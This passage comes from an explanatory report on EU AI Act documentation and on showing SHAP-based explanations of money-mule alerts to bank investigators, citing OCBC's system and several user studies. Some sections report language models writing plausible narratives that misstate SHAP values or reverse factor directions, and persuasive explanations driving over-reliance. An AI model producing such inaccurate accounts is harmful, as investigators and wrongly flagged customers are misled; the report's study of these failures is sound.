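Smaller providers may simplify the Annex IV information. To do so, they must use a form that the Commission has to create and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option, previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises, to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are firms with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The amendment also allows these firms a quality management system proportionate to their size.

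Article 13 has no simplified version for small companies. A 40-person company that sells credit-scoring software to a bank can file shorter technical documentation with the authorities, but it must give the bank the same instructions as a large supplier would. That seems right, because the software is no safer for the applicants it scores when its maker is small.

Harmonised standards could help firms of every size. These are technical standards that the EU has recognised by publishing their references in its Official Journal, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development.

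The finished standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It can help a provider organise the people and procedures behind the technical documentation, but it is not a standard for what good instructions look like. The gap in standards also makes the documentation longer, because Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standards to describe in detail how it met the requirements.

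### Where the forms came from, and how people fill them in

Annex IV uses the word "datasheets", which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues had borrowed from electronics in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Electronic components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use, and the paper proposed the same for datasets. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, proposed short documents that set out a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. At IBM, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues proposed *FactSheets* (2018) for whole AI services, modelled on the declarations in which suppliers state that a product conforms to a standard. All three forms were voluntary and much shorter than an Annex IV file.

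Voluntary forms tend to leave out the information that matters most to an outsider. Liang, Rajani and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were far less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation. Many of these models were presumably hobby projects, so a bank might expect better documentation from a commercial supplier.

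In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that were certified for sale in Europe. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1, and the gaps included training data and limits on deployment. The manufacturers may have told regulators more in confidence, but a hospital choosing between the products would still have had to rely on the information it could get.

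The people who write these documents may not know what an unfamiliar reader needs to be told. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company about how they document data. The practitioners worked ad hoc and often struggled to supply what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. Having an outsider read the draft might fix this, but a longer template won't.

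These studies all predate the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so they can't show how good Annex IV files will be. But they suggest that a validator should first read the entries on limitations, evaluation and the origin of the data.

### How files go wrong

Some developers write the technical documentation only after they finish the model, when they remember that approval requires it. The resulting document makes every choice look inevitable. A validator can recognize it because it mentions no rejected alternatives and its entries all date from the same few days. The validator can also compare those dates with the history of the code. If the developers fixed the threshold in March and first gave a reason for it in September, that reason did not guide the choice, even if it is sincere.

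The remedy is for developers to collect the material as they work. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches engineering practices to the parts of Article 13 for which they can supply information. At the bank, the program that tests each new version could write the precision and recall figures straight into the file, and the developers would then add the reasons.

A file can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. If the bank lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 because it has hired more investigators, every precision and recall figure in both documents becomes wrong. The clearest sign of an outdated file is a version number or threshold that differs from the one on a recent alert, which an auditor can look up if the bank archives its alerts properly. Another sign is an empty list of changes for a model that the developers retrain every quarter.

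The bank can prevent most of this by refusing to release a new version, threshold or data source until a named person has updated the file and checked whether the instructions need to change. That person should also rerun the tests on recent accounts at fixed intervals, because customers' behaviour can change even when the system doesn't. If the bank updated the file but not the instructions, investigators would go on following advice that the bank's own evidence contradicted.

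Complete but unreadable files are harder to catch, since every heading in Annex IV has something under it. The new-account problem might be on page 212, in a chart of 40 groups with no explanation. Readers of such a file keep asking the developers questions whose answers are already in it. A simple test is to give the file to a validator from another department with a few questions, such as how often the model is wrong about new accounts, and see whether he can find the answers in half an hour.

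The last fault is leaving out the deployer's setting, which can do harm even when every figure in the file is correct. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 0.63 for ranking patients who developed sepsis above those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its developer, the software company Epic, had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

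A mule-detection model bought from a supplier could disappoint in the same way. If the supplier tested it at banks where most customers earn a salary, the results would be a poor guide for a bank whose customers are mostly students. A performance table that doesn't state the kind of institution, customers or period it covers is a warning sign. A bank given such a table should run the model on its own past accounts before any investigator sees an alert, and put its own figures next to the supplier's in the instructions.

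## Explaining one alert to the investigator who must act on it

The technical file and the instructions for use cover the mule model in general, but the investigator with the 0.86 alert has to decide about one student. Under the matrix, she gets a level-2 explanation, which shows a few reasons next to the payments behind them. The bank's software produces this explanation in five steps. The software computes how much each input contributed to the score, selects the contributions worth showing, puts them into words that investigators use, attaches the records behind each one, and adds what the bank knows about how often such alerts are wrong.

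### From the score back to its inputs

The bank's model adds up its evidence in log-odds, then converts the total into a score. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and log-odds of x convert to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x).

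SHAP begins with a base value, the model's average output over a reference set of accounts. It then divides the gap between that average and this account's output among the inputs. Here the base value is −3.00, which corresponds to a probability of 4.7 per cent.

| | Contribution | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| Sudden rise in inflows | +2.20 | −0.80 | 31% |
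| Money passed on within a day | +1.60 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Links to reported accounts | +1.10 | 1.90 | 87% |
| Long-held account | −0.40 | 1.50 | 82% |
| Everything else | +0.32 | 1.82 | 86% |

The student's current account is only four months old. The −0.40 comes from a savings account that the student has held at the same bank since childhood.

A contribution of +1.10 triples the odds wherever it appears in the list, but its effect on the probability depends on the order. In the table, the links raise the probability from 69 to 87 per cent. If they came first, they would raise it from 4.7 to 13 per cent. A screen that credits the links with "18 percentage points" is therefore showing a figure that depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

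Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula for the contribution φ of an input i:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, and f(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added.

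Suppose a model has only two inputs, the inflows and the speed, and outputs −3.00 with neither, −1.50 with the inflows alone, −2.10 with the speed alone and 0.80 with both. The inflows add 1.50 if they come first and 2.90 if they come second, so their contribution is the average, 2.20. The speed adds 0.90 or 2.30, which averages 1.60. With hundreds of inputs nobody could try every combination, but a version called TreeSHAP computes the exact values quickly for models made of decision trees.

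### Choosing the reasons and putting them into words

Real mule models have far more inputs than the table has lines. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses 280. Many of them measure the same behaviour over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so a single burst of incoming money could take four of the top five places in a plain ranking. Since SHAP contributions add up, developers can sum the contributions of related inputs before ranking them.

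The selection should include something that counts in the customer's favour. An investigator who sees only three suspicious facts cannot know that the savings account lowered the score. She should also see how much the list leaves out, because a short list can omit a lot. The +0.32 for everything else could be the sum of many tiny contributions, or of +2.00 and −1.68. In OCBC's tests, the fifteen most influential inputs accounted for about 46 per cent of the total size of all SHAP contributions.

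Some inputs that strongly influence a model's score are poor reasons to give an investigator. At OCBC, the customer's age had the most influence overall, and older customers tended to score higher, but an investigator can't ask customers to explain their age. The bank would do better to ask the validator whether the model should use age at all than to hide it under "everything else", which would make the explanation less faithful.

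The next step is to reword the developer's labels for the investigator. For example, "inflow_7d_vs_180d = 11.4" becomes "€4,200 came in over the weekend, against about €370 in a normal week". The wording should stick to what the model measured. The model measured how quickly the money left, which was within a day, but it has no input for whether the customer was trying to hide anything.

Investigators may reuse the explanation's wording, so a careless phrase on the screen can end up in the student's record. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reviews research finding that finance professionals need explanations to help them write a file note or answer a regulator's question.

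### Attaching the evidence and the doubts

Each reason should open the records behind it. The inflows reason should open the six payments, with their times, payers and references. The links reason should open the login history of the student's phone, which somebody once used for an account that the bank later reported. If the last login to that account came five weeks before the student's first login, the student may have bought the phone second-hand. The investigator can see this only if the screen shows the dates as well as the warning.

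She also needs to be able to move from the highlighted payments to the full history. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic transfers that included planted laundering patterns. They then used an explanation method to identify the parts of the payment network behind the model's outputs. These parts overlapped with the planted patterns by 21.4 per cent on average, measured as the shared part divided by everything in either set. That was well above a baseline of 1.0 per cent, but an investigator who looked only at the highlights would miss much of the pattern.

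The last step is to state how far to trust the alert. In the bank's own test, alerts on accounts more than 90 days old all scored at least 0.80, but only 60 per cent were for confirmed mules. The score of 0.86 therefore cannot mean an 86 per cent chance that the account is a mule. The bank should either show the investigator the 60 per cent figure or correct the scores. OCBC corrects its scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to the outcomes of past cases. Among reviewed cases that scored 0.8 or more, the average gap between the score and the actual share of mules was about two percentage points. A bank that corrects its scores must also adjust the contributions, or the contributions will no longer add up to the score on the screen.

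Shahbazi and colleagues express doubt in another way, using conformal prediction. Their system answers "laundering", "legitimate" or both, and "both" marks a case for human review. They set the cut-offs on past cases so that, for each kind of transfer, the answer includes the correct label about 90 per cent of the time. But that rate holds over many cases and doesn't measure how sure anyone can be about the student.

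After these five steps, the investigator's screen might read:

> This account scored 0.86, and alerts start at 0.80. About four in ten alerts on accounts more than 90 days old concern honest customers. The score rose because €4,200 came in over the weekend from six new payers, against about €370 in a normal week (open payments), and nearly all of it left within a day (open transfers). It also rose because this phone has logged in to an account that the bank has reported (open logins). The customer has held a savings account here since childhood, which lowered the score. The model has no information about how the payers are connected to the customer or what the money was for.

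The last line points the investigator to the question she should ask the student.

### Why subtracting a reason does not give a counterfactual

If the investigator subtracts the +1.10 for the links from the total, 0.72 remains, which corresponds to a score of 0.67, below the threshold. This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't justify adding to the screen that there would have been no alert without the links.

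The two-input model shows why. It outputs 0.80 with both inputs, and SHAP attributes 1.60 to the speed, so subtraction gives −0.80. But without the speed, the model actually outputs −1.50. The two inputs together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits this extra equally between them. Removing the speed eliminates all of the extra, but subtracting the speed's SHAP contribution removes only half of it.

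The phrase "without the links" also implies the wrong comparison. It describes an account with zero links, but a SHAP contribution measures this account against the average of a reference set. Changing one fact may also change others. If the phone had never logged in to the reported account, for example, the count of accounts that share the phone would be lower.

To find out what would have happened, the bank has to change the inputs and run the model again. Suppose it sets the links to zero, adjusts the related count and gets 0.83. The alert would have arrived anyway, and the claim on the screen would have been false. This can happen if links raise the score a lot on accounts with little activity but add little when money is moving through quickly.

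Rerunning the model is useful when the investigator discovers that an input is misleading. If the student proves that the phone was second-hand, the investigator can rerun the model without the link to see whether the alert remains. The score is then 0.83, which is still high enough to trigger the alert, so the investigator still has to ask about the €4,200.

### Lists, charts, past cases and written text

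The ranked list of reasons on the screen above is quick to read and easy to check against the records, but it doesn't show how inputs work together. Fast outgoing payments may mean little on their own and a great deal after a burst of incoming payments from strangers, but the list shows the two as separate facts.

A bar chart can show the same contributions. The usual one for SHAP is the waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended, like the running total in the table. Readers can see the proportions at a glance, but only if they know what the inputs mean and what the scale is. A chart can still work if its designers also translate the inputs and the scale for investigators, as at the French bank that held workshops with its compliance experts.

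A counterfactual, such as a score of 0.74 if the money had stayed for two days, gives a sense of how close the case was. Many such statements can be true of one alert, so the software has to select which to show. They are more useful to a customer who can still change something than to an investigator, who is judging what has already happened. They also describe only the model's behaviour, so waiting two days would lower a money mule's score without changing the fact that the person is a mule.

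Similar past cases are closer to how investigators already think. The screen could show three earlier accounts with the same pattern and how each case ended. Developers must choose how to measure similarity, which is difficult because two accounts can have matching inflows even though one belongs to a student and the other to a shop. The outcomes are earlier investigators' decisions, so an investigator could treat an old mistake as a precedent. The bank would also have to remove details about the other customers.

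The newest form is a narrative, a short text that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) writes from the SHAP values. Unlike a list, it can connect the reasons, but the language model may add connections that aren't in the mule model. All these forms except past cases also depend on how stable the underlying method is, which the validator is responsible for testing.

### How OCBC turns SHAP values into text

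In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues described OCBC's system, a real counterpart to the invented one. Its classifier is LightGBM, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its 280 inputs cover transactions, the customer's age and accounts, connections to other customers, sudden changes in activity and the channels the customer uses. The bank trained it on accounts the police had ordered seized, cases its own analysts had decided, and extra unlabelled customers it presumed were not mules. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The alert threshold is 0.8, as at the invented bank.

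TreeSHAP then divides each alert's log-odds among the 280 inputs, and the software keeps the ten largest contributions in either direction. It gives a language model the name, value, contribution and direction of each of those inputs, along with the customer's score and percentile. The production prompt also supplies a plain description of each input and benchmark values from other cases, so that the text can describe a number as high or normal.

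Under OCBC's rules, the language model may cite only the ten inputs it has received and must not speculate beyond the data. It must fill in a fixed structure of red flags, reasons and references to the inputs that support them. The bank runs the language model on its own hardware so that customer data stays inside the bank, and its experts periodically rate the narratives.

The structure has no place for reassuring facts, only for red flags. Some of the ten contributions may have lowered the score, but the prompt specifies suspicious patterns that explain the score. At the invented bank, the explanation might omit the student's savings account or present it as suspicious.

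To choose among three language models, OCBC had evaluators rate the models' explanations of 20 alerts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy and took 5.7 seconds per alert. It scored only 2.90 for completeness, or how well the text covered the signals an analyst would expect. All three models sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally tenfold, and misinterpreted the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts were for confirmed money mules, so the comparison did not test explanations of alerts about honest customers.

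The bank first showed analysts a waterfall plot beside the score, but switched to narratives after they complained that the plot took too long to read and required them to know the model's input definitions. Instead of "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34", they could now read about "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts reported that the narratives took less mental effort and helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before opening a full investigation. They also valued warnings about customers who had moved little money so far, whom they could watch for a few weeks. Much of the difficulty with the charts seems to have come from the labels, so plain labels might have removed some of it as well.

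### What the rise in yield can support

OCBC's main measure is yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as mules. It rose from 61 per cent under the old rules to 89 per cent under the new system, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. On those figures, confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 a month to about 269. Zhang and colleagues also report 89 per cent for 400 cases from December 2025, so it is not quite clear which reviews the 89 per cent describes.

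This gain reflects the whole system, because OCBC added the narratives at the same time as it replaced a set of fixed rules with a classifier that combines hundreds of inputs. A better classifier would raise yield even if nobody read the narratives. To isolate the narratives' effect, the bank would have had to give some analysts the same alerts without them. The evidence for the narratives themselves is what analysts said in feedback sessions, and the deployment had lasted one month with a team of three.

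Yield also has a weakness as a test of any explanation, because the people who read the explanation decide whether the alert counts as correct. Suppose two analysts review the same 100 alerts, of which 70 concern real mules. The analyst given a persuasive narrative confirms 85, and the other, without one, confirms 70. The first has the higher yield but has wrongly accused at least 15 customers. In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found signs that narratives led people to follow an AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

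The OCBC figures don't show that this happened there. But the bank retrains the model on analysts' decisions, so if analysts wrongly confirmed any customers, the next version would be trained to flag more people like them. To rule this out, a bank could have a second analyst decide a sample of cases from the records alone, or check later whether the police or other banks reached the same conclusion.

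Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the results come from one bank, and mules may behave differently elsewhere. Police orders can arrive late, analysts disagree about borderline cases, and some customers in the "non-mule" data are probably undetected mules. Inputs such as age and country can stand in for characteristics on which the bank must not discriminate. Despite the constraints, the language model can write plausible sentences that subtly misrepresent the SHAP values. The bank therefore does not treat the text alone as sufficient grounds for action against a customer, and its analysts make the final decision.

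### Plausible text with the wrong reasons

The errors that Zhang and colleagues worry about are common in some language models and rare in others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each model received the three largest SHAP contributions for each of 400 cases. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated the direction of a contribution correctly 98.6 per cent of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 71.2 per cent.

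The mistakes were systematic. In 86 per cent of the errors about direction, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always improved the person's prospects in the predictive model, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently following the assumption that more experience is better. When all three main factors were favourable, two of the models presented good facts as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had past difficulties.

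These habits are dangerous in a mule investigation because the investigator already expects an alert to contain bad news, so she is unlikely to question a sentence that treats the student's old savings account as a cover. Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for 37 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men, because more women than men had one to five years of experience. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not have solved this, since their experience triggered the error.

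One of the two narratives that OCBC published may contain a similar error. It describes a customer who "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that somebody may be misusing established accounts. OCBC's most influential input is the number of days since the customer's birth. If the 32 years came from that input, the narrative misstates the customer's age as a long banking history and wrongly presents it as a red flag. The analyst confirmed the case as a mule, so the alert was correct despite this possible error in its explanation.

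Instructions in a prompt reduce such errors but can't rule them out. Van den Bulck and colleagues stated in their prompts that the predictive model had not used students' health, but three of the language models still mentioned it in some explanations. A bank can also check the finished text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check in which a language model extracts every factor, value, direction and rank from the text, and a simple rule compares them with the SHAP table. The extraction can also fail. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar method and found it fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives they checked by hand.

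Such a check would catch a tenfold exaggeration but would probably miss the 32 years, because the text may give the right number and misstate what it means. For a model with few inputs, it is safer to have people write one sentence per input in advance and let the software fill in the amounts. The result reads less smoothly, but the bank can approve every sentence before an investigator sees it. A bank whose model has 280 inputs has more reason to use a language model, and if it uses one, it should keep the ranked list and the records beside the text.

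### What Article 14 asks of the screen

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The provider can build measures for this into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

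The mule model is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, so Article 14 would not bind the invented bank. The article is still a useful checklist for any screen that people act on. It does not prescribe a form of explanation, so either a ranked list or a narrative could meet it, provided that the investigator interprets the score correctly.

The wording on automation bias requires the provider only to enable people to stay aware of the tendency, which is easier than showing that they resist it. A line at the bottom of every alert saying "AI systems can make mistakes" might satisfy the wording without changing anyone's behaviour. Awareness is also harder to maintain as a model improves. By OCBC's own figures, an analyst at the bank who confirmed every alert without reading it would be right almost nine times in ten.

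The investigator's power to disregard the score depends on how much effort it takes to use. If reporting the student takes one click but closing the alert takes a form and a manager's approval, she will seldom override the model, even though she is legally allowed to. The bank can ask for the same short note in both cases, naming the record on which she based her decision. Her manager should not count closed alerts against her, since four in ten alerts at the bank are supposed to be closed.

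Stopping the system also needs preparation, because payments continue while the model is off. If investigators notice at the start of term that half the queue is students forwarding house deposits, they need to know who can switch the model off and which older rules to use to detect money mules until the developers have fixed it.

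## Testing whether an explanation improves the investigator's decisions

The invented bank's screen now shows the investigator reasons, records and an error rate. The case for showing the reasons so far rests on the argument that she can't start work until she knows what the pattern is. To find out whether the reasons help, the bank has to compare her decisions with and without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as the average accuracy of people who have the explanation minus the average accuracy of people who don't.

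### How to run the test

Both groups in the comparison must see the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier study of five anaesthetists for comparing doctors who had a risk score and SHAP values with doctors who had neither. That comparison can't show whether the SHAP values added anything to the score. The rise in yield at OCBC has the same problem.

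They ask for a real task, real data, participants who do the job professionally, and a comparison large enough to isolate the effect of the explanation. Many studies replace the real task with an easier one, such as guessing the model's output from its explanation. An investigator doesn't have to guess the score, because it is on her screen. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that how well people guessed did not predict whether explanations helped people with real decisions.

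The bank could use archived alerts whose outcomes it now knows, preferably from the police or another bank rather than from an investigator who had read the same explanation. The sample should keep the real share of honest customers, about four in ten. Software would assign each alert at random to one of three screens. The first shows the score, the error rate and the records. The second adds the reasons. The third is a placebo that instead adds reasons drawn at random from the model's inputs. If investigators do as well with random reasons as with real ones, the content of the reasons isn't helping them. The placebo should be used only on archived alerts, since nobody should decide about a live customer on the basis of invented reasons.

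The bank should record wrongly confirmed alerts and wrongly closed alerts separately, along with the time each decision took. The test also needs many alerts. Suppose investigators are right 70 per cent of the time without reasons, and the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. It needs about 290 alerts per screen to detect a rise to 80 per cent, and about 1,250 to detect a rise to 75 per cent.

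### Three fraud analysts in 2021

Two linked experiments on card fraud come closest to this design, and anyone making later claims about explanations for investigators has to account for their results. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the earlier one, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), with three professional analysts and a fraud model that an online retailer was already using. The model handled the clearest purchases automatically, so the analysts saw only the uncertain ones.

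The analysts judged 200 purchases from their details alone and another 200 with the model's score added. They then judged 300 with each of three explanation methods: SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case; and TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through the model's decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

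With only the details of each purchase, the analysts were right 62 per cent of the time and took about 60 seconds per purchase. Adding the model's score cut the time to 45 seconds but also cut accuracy to 51 per cent. With explanations, accuracy recovered to between 57 and 60 per cent, still below what the analysts achieved without the model. Jesus and colleagues, who ran the study, reported that this gain was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant, and people sometimes cite it as evidence that explanations work.

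The researchers had also rebalanced the sample so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, whereas the real share among such purchases was about 15 per cent. Analysts used to approving most purchases will miss a lot of fraud in a sample like that, and these analysts caught at most 36 per cent of it.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy was a poor measure for this job, since it treats a blocked $20 purchase and a missed $2,000 fraud as equal mistakes. For their own experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

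PDR = Σ [ Bᵢ × (β + δλ) + Mᵢ × α ] × vᵢ / Σ [ Lᵢ × (1 + λ) × vᵢ ]

Here vᵢ is the value of purchase i. Bᵢ is 1 if the analyst blocked a legitimate purchase, Mᵢ is 1 if the analyst missed a fraud, and Lᵢ is 1 if the purchase was legitimate; otherwise each is 0. The other symbols are estimates from the retailer's data and from the analysts:

- λ = 3: a satisfied customer will later spend three times the value of this purchase.
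- β = 0.5: a blocked customer has a 50 per cent chance of giving up on the purchase.
- δ = 0.1: a blocked customer has a 10 per cent chance of never coming back.
- α = 3: a missed fraud costs three times its value. The paper lists this as −3 because it is negative revenue, but in a sum of losses it counts as 3.

Blocking a legitimate purchase therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving one earns 1 + 3 = 4 times its value. Suppose two analysts each review the same four purchases and make one mistake:

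| Purchase | First analyst | Loss | Second analyst | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, $100 | Blocks | $80 | Approves | $0 |
| Legitimate, $300 | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| Fraudulent, $50 | Blocks | $0 | Blocks | $0 |
| Fraudulent, $400 | Blocks | $0 | Approves | $1,200 |
| Total loss | | $80 | | $1,200 |

The possible revenue is 4 × ($100 + $300) = $1,600. Both analysts are 75 per cent accurate, but the first has a regret of $80 / $1,600 = 5 per cent and the second has one of $1,200 / $1,600 = 75 per cent.

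The bank looking for money mules can't copy the retailer's weights, because they count only the retailer's losses. A shopper whose card fails can often pay with another one, but a student whose account is blocked may miss a rent payment, and that harm barely affects the bank's revenue. The bank's board should approve its weights, since the board already decides how many wrongly blocked customers the bank will accept.

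### The same analysts in 2022

Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts, kept the real fraud rate of 15 per cent and used 500 purchases per condition. The analysts could now also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers used two placebo conditions to test whether any list of reasons would work as well as a real explanation. One showed random inputs, and the other plainly irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number.

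| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Regret | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
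| Details, score and random reasons | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant reasons | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

None of the differences in regret was statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other values for the weights. The real explanations did no better than the random ones. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, though not with LIME.

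The accuracy column shows why the researchers wanted another measure. An analyst who approved every purchase without looking would be right 85 per cent of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13 per cent, which is worse than any in the table.

The times include ten minutes for each escalated purchase. Analysts escalated 5.9 per cent of purchases without the score and 2.2 per cent with it. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. With SHAP, analysts took 16 seconds longer than with the score alone, about 6 of them because they escalated slightly more purchases. They presumably spent the rest reading and checking.

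The study's design limits how strongly this result counts against explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The three analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. They may therefore have spent extra time with SHAP partly because it was new to them, and practice may have contributed to their better results with the score than with the details alone. They had no feedback on their mistakes to help them learn to use the explanations. They also saw only purchases the model was unsure about, where its reasons may be least useful.

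Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, who already had the purchase details in front of them. The mule investigator's evidence is scattered over months of payments and login records, so a reason that points her straight to six payments might save her a search that the fraud analysts never had to make. This is an untested guess, and the bank should not assume that the reasons are worth showing.

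### Following the machine too often

A study may find no change in accuracy because the explanation led people to accept more of the model's correct outputs and also more of its wrong ones. Several newer experiments have found the second effect, which is called over-reliance.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. In it, 228 screeners decided which of 48 real global health proposals should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an older language model, and some also saw its written rationale. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as the others. On objective criteria, which screeners could check against the proposal, the rationale made no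 significant difference.

A newer version of the study also assessed the quality of the screeners' decisions by comparing them with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject a proposal, including proposals the panel wanted to keep.

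In the narrative experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants' extra reliance was largely on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy did not change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations neither harmed nor helped participants' accuracy after a wrong prediction. Participants were right 33.67 per cent of the time in these cases, both before and after reading the explanation.

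Expertise sometimes protects people from wrong AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6 per cent, and an answer with a written explanation reduced it by 21.1 per cent, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* notes that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The physicians resisted wrong explanations much better. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 per cent with explanations and 25.8 per cent with the answer alone, a difference that was not statistically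 significant. They did become better at knowing when to be confident, which would be useful to an investigator who has to choose between blocking an account and asking a question first.

### Rejecting a correct score

Explanations can also push people the other way. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judge whether a newly unemployed person will still be out of work a year later. At three job centres, 79 counsellors saw a model's risk score and six SHAP factors, while 77 at three others saw only the score. The researchers later checked who had found work.

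The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors believed the opposite. When the model gave a high risk and SHAP listed college education, the accuracy of counsellors with SHAP was about 10 percentage points lower than that of counsellors without it, beyond a smaller general difference between the two groups. Most of that loss came from cases in which they overrode a correct score because they disagreed with the reason shown.

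The researchers randomised only six job centres, so some local difference could explain part of the result. Still, this field test is the closest to what the mule bank plans to do, with real staff, real cases and a comparison group that saw the score. An investigator convinced that shared phones mean nothing could make the same mistake when the screen lists the student's phone among its reasons.

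### Where explanations have helped

Some experts make better decisions with explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that explanations improved specialists' performance on real-world job tasks. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explanations helped with tutoring decisions under certain conditions, mainly for novices.

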